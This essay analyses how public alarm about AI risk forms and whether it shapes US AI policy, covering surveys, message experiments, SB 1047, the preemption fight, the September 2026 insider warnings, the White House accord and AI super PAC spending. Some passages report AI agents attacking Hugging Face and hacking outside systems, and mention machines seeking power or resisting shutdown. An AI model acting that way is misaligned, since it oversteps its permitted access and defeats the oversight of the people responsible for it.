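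An earlier survey seems to contradict this one. In 2023 a group focused on existential risk asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Most gave a probability of at least 5%, as Wilson, an advocate of public outreach, points out.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 90% chance that it will spread enough false information to damage elections. That researcher would answer 5% when asked for the probability of extinction, but may well write "misinformation" when asked for one worry. The open question records only the worry that comes to mind first. Asking for a probability shows what people think of a danger they might never have mentioned, but it also prompts them to consider that danger, and they have to give a number even though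 they may have no good way to produce one.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer the open question because, they argue, asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, but policy on rare disasters depends on how likely and how severe they are, and a question about people's greatest worry can miss such risks. Few people would name a reactor meltdown, for example, even in a country that needs strict nuclear safety rules.

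The same difference explains much of the apparent gap between researchers and the public. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from asking people about a concern directly, while the researchers' 3% comes from asking them to name a single worry without prompting. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, they too feared people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own. The real gap is that researchers are more optimistic. Only 9% of the researchers surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Advocates can truthfully tell the public that most researchers who gave a number saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, but not that extinction is most researchers' biggest worry.

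### Experiments with messages

Researchers can test whether a message changes minds by running an experiment that chooses at random who sees which message. Polls aren't enough, because people who have heard a message may differ in other ways from those who haven't.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, people worried more about present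 harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the complaint as a claim about how individuals think. They do not test whether it holds for legislatures, which have limited time. A hearing on extinction may replace one on biased hiring software even if every voter cares about both.

The Seismic Foundation, which works to raise public awareness of AI, reportedly found in a 2025 study that existential framing did worse than other framings. The two findings are compatible, because a headline about extinction can increase fear of extinction and still move people less than one about their children or their jobs. The better message depends on the advocate's aim. The most popular framing may be enough to win support for AI regulation of any kind. But if the aim is a treaty against superintelligence, people who worry only about jobs may be satisfied with a law that retrains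 workers instead.

Wilson ran a much smaller pilot to find out which argument about catastrophe works best. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts, which took about three minutes to read. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% reported more support for federal regulation. Wilson concludes that brief explanations can change public opinion.

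The design can't support that conclusion. Every participant read a text arguing that AI is dangerous, so there was no comparison group. The survey also asked people how the text had changed their views, which encourages the answer the researcher hopes for. In addition, 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. A better experiment would give half the participants the AI text and the other half an unrelated article, such as one about gardening, then ask everyone the same question about AI and compare the two groups.

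Wilson also reports a Cohen's f of 0.228 and interprets it as a moderate effect of the material on concern. But Cohen's f measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it would have been close to zero if all four texts had been equally persuasive, however large their effect. The differences between the texts may also be due to chance, because differences at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if the texts were equally persuasive.

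In private conversations, Wilson had found it effective to explain why a machine with no malice might seek power or resist being switched off. In the experiment, that explanation had the lowest average score for raising concern, at 1.24 points, while a story about people gradually losing control had the highest, at 1.88. This difference still deserves a larger test, but if it holds up, the argument that researchers find most important may be a poor way to begin with strangers.

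Wilson asked for reactions immediately after the reading, when any effect should be strongest. Studies of other subjects suggest that how long an effect lasts depends greatly on the method. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas to different weeks and regions. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in 2016 that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers asked voters to reflect on their own experience, which a short video rarely does. Advocates who pay for advertising about AI should therefore expect to repeat it, and to run it close to when they want people to act.

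### The cost of reaching people

Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 of the participants, or about $1.57 each. If 79% of them became more concerned, as they reported, the cost was about $2 for each person whose concern increased. Paying every American adult $1.57 to read a text would cost roughly $420 million. But most people would not read it for three minutes unless paid, so campaigns usually rely on books, the press and online video, where people choose whether to read or watch.

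Advocates know how much they spend on books, press interviews and videos, but not what that spending achieves. MIRI projected an outreach budget of about $3.2 million for 2026, but nobody has shown how many people its leaders' 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, persuaded. A book holds its readers' attention for hours and lets the author answer objections, and readers pay for it themselves, but many of them were probably interested already. Press interviews reach people who would never buy the book, and they take staff time rather than a fee, but a journalist decides which sentences the audience hears. A video can reach far more people, though a platform may count a view after a few seconds.

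If $3.2 million of outreach produced 10 million views, each view would cost 32 cents. If one viewer in 100 was still more concerned a few months later, each lasting change of mind would cost $32. At one in 10,000, it would cost $3,200, and a meeting with a politician might be a much better use of the money. Nobody has published the actual share of viewers who stay more concerned.

An experiment that could reliably detect a difference of two percentage points would need about 9,800 people who see the message and another 9,800 who see something unrelated. At the price Wilson paid, that would cost about $31,000, or 1% of MIRI's projected outreach budget. Asking the same people again after three months would cost more, but it would show whether the effect had lasted.

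## Whether public alarm changes AI policy

Public alarm about AI reduces the danger only if governments or companies respond to it. Ruthenis expects politicians to respond because they want votes. Political scientists have tested this on thousands of policies unrelated to AI but still disagree about how much influence ordinary Americans have. Their theories make different predictions about AI policy, and three episodes between 2024 and 2026 provide a rough test.

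### Whose opinions predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) reached the most pessimistic conclusion about public influence on policy. Gilens and a team of assistants had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether Americans favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution, representing average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, representing the economic elite. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

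They also measured which side the most powerful interest groups took:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(A + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and A is the number against, with a group that has a mild preference counting as half. Because of the logarithms (ln), each extra group on the same side matters less than the one before. The first opponent moves the index by 0.69 and the eleventh by 0.09.

Gilens and Page found that the opinion of average citizens predicted policy when considered alone. When they added the opinion of affluent people and the positions of interest groups to the same statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. A policy change that one in five affluent people favoured had an 18% chance of happening, and one that four in five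 favoured had a 45% chance. The chance stayed at about 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens wanted the change.

American institutions also make it much easier to block a change than to pass one. Even when 80% of the public favoured a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. The three influences in the model together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

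The "elite" in these data are households at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. This group is more likely to include a programmer who fears losing work to AI than a partner in a venture firm. The results for interest groups are more relevant to investors. A change that five groups strongly opposed and none supported had a 16% chance of adoption, compared with 47% for one that groups strongly favoured.

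### Why the public may have more influence than that

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 policies where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent had more success getting new policies adopted. The government made 37% of the changes that only the affluent majority favoured, and 26% of those that only the middle-income majority favoured.

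Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but they call this "democracy by coincidence" because, in their model, it happens when ordinary people agree with the affluent, who have the influence. If they are right, an advocate wastes money by alarming only people on average incomes. But a bestselling book or a television interview reaches affluent people too, so a public campaign could still work by changing their opinions.

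In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) found a statistical flaw in Gilens's earlier work, which had kept only the policies on which income groups clearly differed. Suppose that among policies the affluent like more than the poor do, raising poor people's support from 20% to 40% raises the chance of adoption from 30% to 40%. Among policies the affluent like less, raising poor people's support from 60% to 80% raises the chance from 20% to 30%. The government responds to the poor in both cases. But someone who pools the four policies will see that the two most popular with the poor pass 25% of the time on average and the two least popular pass 35%, and may wrongly conclude that the government ignores the poor. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

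Enns also points out that the opinions of middle-income and affluent people are so similar (a correlation of 0.94) that these data can't show which group politicians follow. When he treated the public as a whole, policy reflected its preferences, even after accounting for business and other interest groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman was only partly convinced. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*, Gelman (2026) noted that policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do, and that it is hard to believe political influence doesn't rise steeply among the very rich. Enns agrees that the superrich probably have too much influence, but the surveys include too few of them to measure it. The claim that average citizens have no influence is therefore doubtful, and the research doesn't show how much influence someone like Andreessen has.

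### Salience and quiet politics

The public's influence may also depend on how much attention people pay to an issue. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and found that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that the effect grows as an issue becomes more salient, and that it remains strong after accounting for interest groups and elites. He cautioned that these findings may not apply to every kind of issue. The policies Gilens and Page studied were also fairly salient, since pollsters had asked about them, so obscurity alone can't explain why they found so little public influence. But pollsters ask about many subjects that few people think about when they vote.

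The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", meaning that business has less influence over policy when the public pays more attention to an issue (*Quiet Politics and Business Power*, 2011, last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules are technical, and politicians gain few votes by mastering them. Managers therefore usually got the rules they wanted, through skilled lobbying and because legislators deferred to them. Culpepper thinks these advantages matter more than campaign donations.

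Companies also have influence without lobbying. Politicians want investment and jobs, so they try to anticipate which rules would drive companies away. Political scientists call this influence structural power. According to a profile of Pepper Culpepper from the Blavatnik School of Government, Culpepper's department at Oxford, voters can counterbalance it once they start to care about an issue. American Affairs describes a similar finding from a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, even though it is one of America's biggest spenders on lobbying.

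Advocates and companies can both try to change how much attention an issue gets. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a collection of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that this attention is not fixed. AI safety could therefore remain a technical matter for specialists or become something voters ask candidates about. The table shows what each theory predicts when investors and AI companies oppose a popular AI law.

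| Theory | If few voters are paying attention | If many voters are paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gilens and Page | The companies win unless affluent people or other strong groups oppose them | The same |
| Burstein | Public opinion has some effect | Public opinion has a larger effect |
| Culpepper | The companies usually win | The companies can lose |

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

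Support for the bill in polls depended heavily on how pollsters described it. Three surveys by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it. The state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after telling people that it would create a new agency and expose small start-ups to large fines. Respondents probably knew little about the bill beforehand, since the description affected their answers so much. Most neutrally worded questions would probably still have found more support than opposition, but few voters were likely to punish a politician over the bill.

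Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but only after legislators had weakened it, for example by removing the state's power to sue a negligent developer before any harm occurred.

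The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The veto was unusual, since he signed about five out of six bills that reached him that year. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was aware of what the state could lose if they left.

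The result fits both Culpepper's theory and Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups, but it doesn't prove either. Newsom's objections may have been sincere, and the legislators who passed the bill had heard from the same lobbyists. The campaign also partly succeeded. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the audits and the liability for catastrophes, so supporters of regulation got disclosure, the lightest of the three forms of control they had asked for.

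### The 99 to 1 vote and preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. It included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have blocked laws like SB 53 without replacing them with federal safety rules. Technology companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, supported the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate's version, which tied federal broadband money to compliance.

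The opponents had little in common. Democrats wanted to keep state protections for consumers. Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium. Child safety campaigners feared it would cancel laws on chatbots and online abuse. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve her state's law against copying musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted to remove the moratorium.

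The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the moratorium was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Senate was much more closely divided than the vote suggests, since the compromise had seemed to have a reasonable chance of passing a day earlier.

Tech companies lost the fight over the moratorium, and public opinion was on the winning side. But the moratorium's opponents had an advantage that supporters of SB 1047 lacked, because they only had to block a proposal. In Gilens and Page's data, about 70% of proposed changes failed regardless of what average citizens thought. The moratorium had already passed the House, so it had better odds than a typical proposal, but its defeat would not have been surprising even if senators had ignored voters. Tech companies also faced well-organised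 opponents, so the result also fits a theory in which only interest groups matter.

Fear of extinction had little to do with the states keeping their power to pass AI laws. Senators talked about children, musicians and states' rights, which were concrete worries with established organisations behind them. People who worry about extinction still benefited from the result. That suggests advocates can gain from public concern about other harms, at least when they want to prevent a bad law rather than pass a demanding new one.

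Supporters of preemption soon tried again, but in late 2025 they failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so only Congress could remove the states' powers altogether. By mid-2026 supporters of preemption had turned to the Great American AI Act.

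Culpepper's theory would predict this move from a public vote to lawsuits and funding conditions, which attract less attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) found that quiet lobbying seemed "alive and well" even in an age of populism. A public campaign that defeats a measure therefore needs people who will keep watching after the public has lost interest.

### The warnings of September 2026

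On 7 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown in AI research. The next day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes Coxon as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. In a series of posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt, and said senior staff expressed more fear in private than they did to journalists.

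Other employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace terrifying, though he gave no probability of extinction. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers thought they were building something that could kill everyone. Within two days, one of Coxon's posts had 24 million views and the reply from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had 40 million, and by Wednesday night Coxon was on CNN.

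Similar warnings had attracted much less attention than Coxon's posts. Garfinkle passes on several explanations from colleagues at Fortune. One is that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had recently given people a concrete example of AI out of control. Another is that many people were already worried about data centres and jobs. If these explanations are right, Coxon's posts were not the only cause of the alarm and might have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

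The companies responded within days. Hof (2026) reports in *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway* that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and wanted competitors to do the same if the government confirmed that this would not break competition law. Amodei publicly called for "pacing at the frontier". Hof doubted that anything would change, because Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all released new products that same week.

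### The federal response, from "hoax" to audits

Trump's first reaction was to deny the danger. On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI depends on. Huang was on stage at a conference run by All-In, a podcast hosted by technology investors. Trump told the audience that AI would not be taking over and "the whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He also dismissed efforts to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). Huang called predictions of the end of the world unscientific, but he praised Coxon's courage and thought companies should pause or slow down if they felt out of control.

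Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

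Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, with only a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force.

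On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

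The administration nevertheless made the accord more specific. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). SpaceX had replaced xAI among the six after the two merged. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. In less than three months, a president who had called the danger a hoax had asked the leading companies to submit to audits, though he had not required it by law.

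### Public alarm and its rivals

The timing suggests that public alarm had some effect. Trump changed his position five weeks before the midterm elections, while the warnings were spreading and polls showed that most Americans were worried about AI. But several other pressures were growing at the same time.

Security incidents are the most obvious alternative explanation for the federal action. Basu presents the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, and the companies' promise about hacking addresses those failures directly. The incidents also helped frighten the public, so alarm and federal action could have risen together even if officials responded only to the incidents and ignored public opinion.

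The timing is weak evidence that public outcry contributed to the accord. The Hugging Face attack was public knowledge by the summer, when Bernie Sanders cited it in his demand for a pause, but the accord came only after the outcry in September. If the attack alone had been enough, the government could have acted sooner. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed other failures in the meantime, and officials need time to negotiate with six companies.

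The companies' wishes probably mattered too. OpenAI had asked the government whether competitors could legally slow down together, and both it and Anthropic had called for more oversight. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, suggests that a slowdown might suit the leading laboratories by protecting their position. But the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so the companies that wanted a slowdown got less than they had asked for. Its terms were mild enough for Nvidia and Meta to sign as well. If lobbying explains the accord, the whole industry did the lobbying, and it could accept audits more easily than a law.

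Pressure had also been building inside the administration for months. In June, before the public outcry, national security officials in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. That order was much more severe than anything the government did after the September warnings. Officials can evidently restrict AI without voters demanding it, and public fear doesn't guarantee that they will do more. Clayton's appointment to lead the task force suggests that security officials remained influential in the autumn.

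Public alarm probably made it harder for Trump to do nothing, and may have made the accord happen sooner. That would explain why he moved so quickly from ridicule to a televised signing. The effect of public alarm on the terms is harder to see, since they are close to what a united industry might have written for itself. This kind of agreement would suit a president who wanted to calm voters without upsetting investors.

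Data centres are a useful comparison because opposition to them was widespread and local. On the day of the accord, reporters asked Trump whether his support for data centres would hurt Republicans in November. He replied that the companies would make communities "happy" through large contributions, and he continued to support rapid construction. The companies kept the policy they needed most even though voters were paying attention. This is consistent with Culpepper's theory, under which business can lose when the public is watching but does not always lose.

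The White House set deadlines a month after the election, when Trump could have let the accord fade. This is modest evidence that something more lasting than worry about the election was driving the policy, perhaps security officials or the companies themselves, though public alarm may simply not have died down. The deadlines leave open who will choose the auditors, whether the public will see their findings and what happens to a company that fails an audit. Until those questions are settled, the accord is worth much less than a law that requires audits.

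It is too early to tell how the episode will end. Gilens and Page gave the government four years to act, so by their standard a law passed as late as 2030 would still count as a response to the public opinion of 2026. They also left out 84 policies that the government had adopted only in part. The accord resembles those cases. Partial concessions may be a common response to public alarm, and studies that count only clear successes and failures leave them out.

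### Insiders who alarm the public

The September warnings had elements of both elite and public outreach. Experts inside the most important companies published them where anyone could read them. Journalists and celebrities then repeated them to people who had never heard of alignment, and within a week the president felt he had to respond.

Years of elite outreach may have made this possible. Siegler, who is sceptical of the warnings, notes that many of the worried employees have ties to the Rationalist movement, which grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing. He thinks they chose to work on AI because they already feared it, and that readers should take this bias into account. This is a fair reason not to treat every employee's fear as independent evidence of danger. If he is right, essays written for a small audience two decades ago may also have helped put alarmed people inside the companies,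 where the public would eventually listen to them. An evaluation of those essays after five years would have missed this effect, which was one of their largest.

Ruthenis had given up on experts as an audience, but in September the most effective messengers turned out to be experts who already thought AI was dangerous. They could describe what their colleagues believed, and some stood to lose money by speaking, whereas campaigners who say the same things have less first-hand knowledge and less to lose. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

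Research on corporate scandals offers another explanation for their success. The podcast *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026) presents work by Culpepper and Taeku Lee, who find that scandals can mobilise the public against powerful companies, as happened after the financial crisis. An employee who resigns and accuses the company of recklessness turns an abstract risk into a story about people who knew of a danger and carried on. News reports about ignored warnings also depend on insiders. On the day of the accord, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

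Advocates can't control when a resignation or scandal happens, but they can prepare for one. They can support laws that protect whistleblowers, such as SB 53, and help worried employees explain technical problems to journalists. They can also have a specific bill ready, and legislators who already understand it, before the next wave of alarm. ControlAI's briefings could help with this even if few of the politicians it meets act immediately. In September 2026, the public was alarmed and the companies were willing to sign something, but they signed only a single page of promises.

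## Investors' election spending in 2026

Only Congress could turn the promises of September 2026 into law. Investors who opposed strict AI rules had already spent a year trying to influence who would be elected to Congress. Supporters of stricter rules had also raised AI money. The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June and, on a smaller scale, in the midterm elections of 3 November.

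### Leading the Future and its donors

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that said it had $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) lists the network's other early backers as Joe Lonsdale, an investor whom Trump's allies had courted in 2024; Ron Conway, an investor who usually gives to Democrats; and the AI search company Perplexity.

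The network's mission, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), is to oppose policies that hold back innovation or help China overtake the United States in AI, along with the people who support those policies. In practice, it wants a single national set of AI rules that would preempt state rules. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the industry argues that fifty different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes the network's reply that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

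Four people gave $75 million of the $75.8 million that the network's super PACs had disclosed by July 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026, while Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The page is part of a tracker of election spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries, which Molly White, an independent researcher, bases on federal filings. Conway's firm gave $500,000 and Perplexity $100,000. Because Andreessen and Horowitz provided two-thirds of the money, it is misleading to call this the spending of tech investors in general. Persuading those two to stop would have deprived the network of most of its money, but Andreessen is probably among the investors least likely to be persuaded.

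The network announced much larger totals than it disclosed in its filings. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that it claimed more than $125 million, while its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million. By April it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges that donors had not yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

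### The method the network took from crypto

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. Crypto groups spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised a very large sum, spent it on friendly candidates in both parties, and attacked a few opponents so heavily that other politicians noticed. If politicians believe a network will attack them this way, it doesn't have to do so often. Fairshake almost immediately took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat whom the industry disliked, lost his seat in 2024.

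Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes Leading the Future as an attempt to repeat that success. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run it. Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman since 2023 and once worked for the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, while Moffatt heads a Republican digital firm. The network's Think Big super PAC spends on Democrats, and American Mission spends on Republicans. Although Andreessen and Horowitz had allied themselves with Trump in 2024, their network spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $18.8 million supporting Republicans. It also spent $8.2 million against one Democrat and nothing against Republicans.

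Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election-spending watchdog, filed a complaint in May accusing both of Leading the Future's party arms of unlawfully concealing whom they pay. The network has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces these rules, currently has too few members to decide the complaint.

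### Public First and Anthropic

The rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It has the same structure, with a Democratic arm led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and a Republican arm led by Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Public First also wants federal regulation of AI, but it opposes overriding state laws until the federal rules are strong enough to replace them. The networks' stated positions therefore differ mainly on how strict federal rules must be before they override state laws.

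Anthropic is the network's chief funder. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent so much (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the gift couldn't be spent on elections, but the organisation can use it for policy work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

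White told WYSU that the contest mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Citation Needed's *Networks* adds that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would benefit its own business, the same suspicion Andreessen raises with his theory of Baptists and bootleggers. Even if many people who fear extinction welcome Public First's success, it may therefore also serve Anthropic's commercial interests.

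### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. By 19 February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First responded by spending an initial $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

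In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept investigation, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores by the June vote. Most of the money supported him, so headlines about AI money "against Bores" can be misleading.

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
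| Public First | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| All super PACs supporting Bores, including Public First | For Bores | $19.4 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The lower figure for Public First is Sledge's total minus Leading the Future's share, and the higher one comes from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The publication Transformer estimated the total for all of Bores's supporters, and AIChief repeats its estimate. This estimate explains why some reports put the cost of the fight at $27 million.

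Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic member of the Assembly. AI investors had attacked Bores, the author of an AI law, but their spending may not explain his loss. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher was expected to win anyway, and super PACs spent more than twice as much helping Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the network's $8.2 million didn't give it an ally in Congress. The result was just as disappointing for Public First, whose largest investment was in Bores.

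In an interview with The Intercept, Bores argued that the money had at least raised the profile of AI as a political issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also says that the industry's groups made AI more visible to voters. Bores, as a defeated candidate, has an obvious reason to make this argument, and the polls give it little support. In Gallup's July survey, taken within weeks of the primary, hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem. The fight may have raised the issue among Manhattan voters, journalists and other politicians, but it had no visible effect on how much AI mattered to voters nationally. It also kept Bores, who had already written an AI law, out of Congress, where he could have started on a federal one without having to learn the subject.

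### How White and The Intercept count competitive races

After June, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. On election day, White (2026) reported in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that 72% of the money had gone to competitive races, but the two figures measure different things, so both can be right.

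White's percentage combines crypto and AI spending. Crypto groups had spent $170.5 million, $64 million of it on the Ohio Senate race, and AI groups had spent $79 million. White also counted close primaries as competitive, including the Bores race. Sledge looked only at AI money and counted only close general elections. White used the Cook Political Report's ratings of which races were close, while The Intercept used ratings from a site called FiftyPlusOne.

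Spending totals allow a rough check of Sledge's figure. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future's spending in competitive races was about $2.3 million, or 4% of the combined $59.2 million. If all of Public First's general election spending also went to competitive races, the share would be 6%. Counting the Bores primary as competitive too would raise it to about 40%. AI groups spent heavily where the outcome was in doubt, but mostly in that one Democratic primary, and very little where control of Congress was at stake.

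White's $79 million total for AI includes spending on both sides of the argument about regulation, so not all of it was the industry's attempt to prevent regulation. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million, less than half of the total.

### South Carolina

The exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Senator Lindsey Graham died suddenly in July 2026, and the governor appointed his sister, Darline Graham, to the seat. She won the Republican nomination in a runoff in August. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting her, more than it spent on any other candidate it backed. (Counts published in the two days after the election put the sum at $4.1 million to $4.8 million.)

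Graham's Democratic opponent, the paediatrician Annie Andrews, used that support against her. Andrews's campaign website, Data Center Darline (2026), named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the source of the money, linked them to Graham's vote for tax breaks for data centres, and warned of higher electricity and water bills. Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier and that had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in the 1990s.

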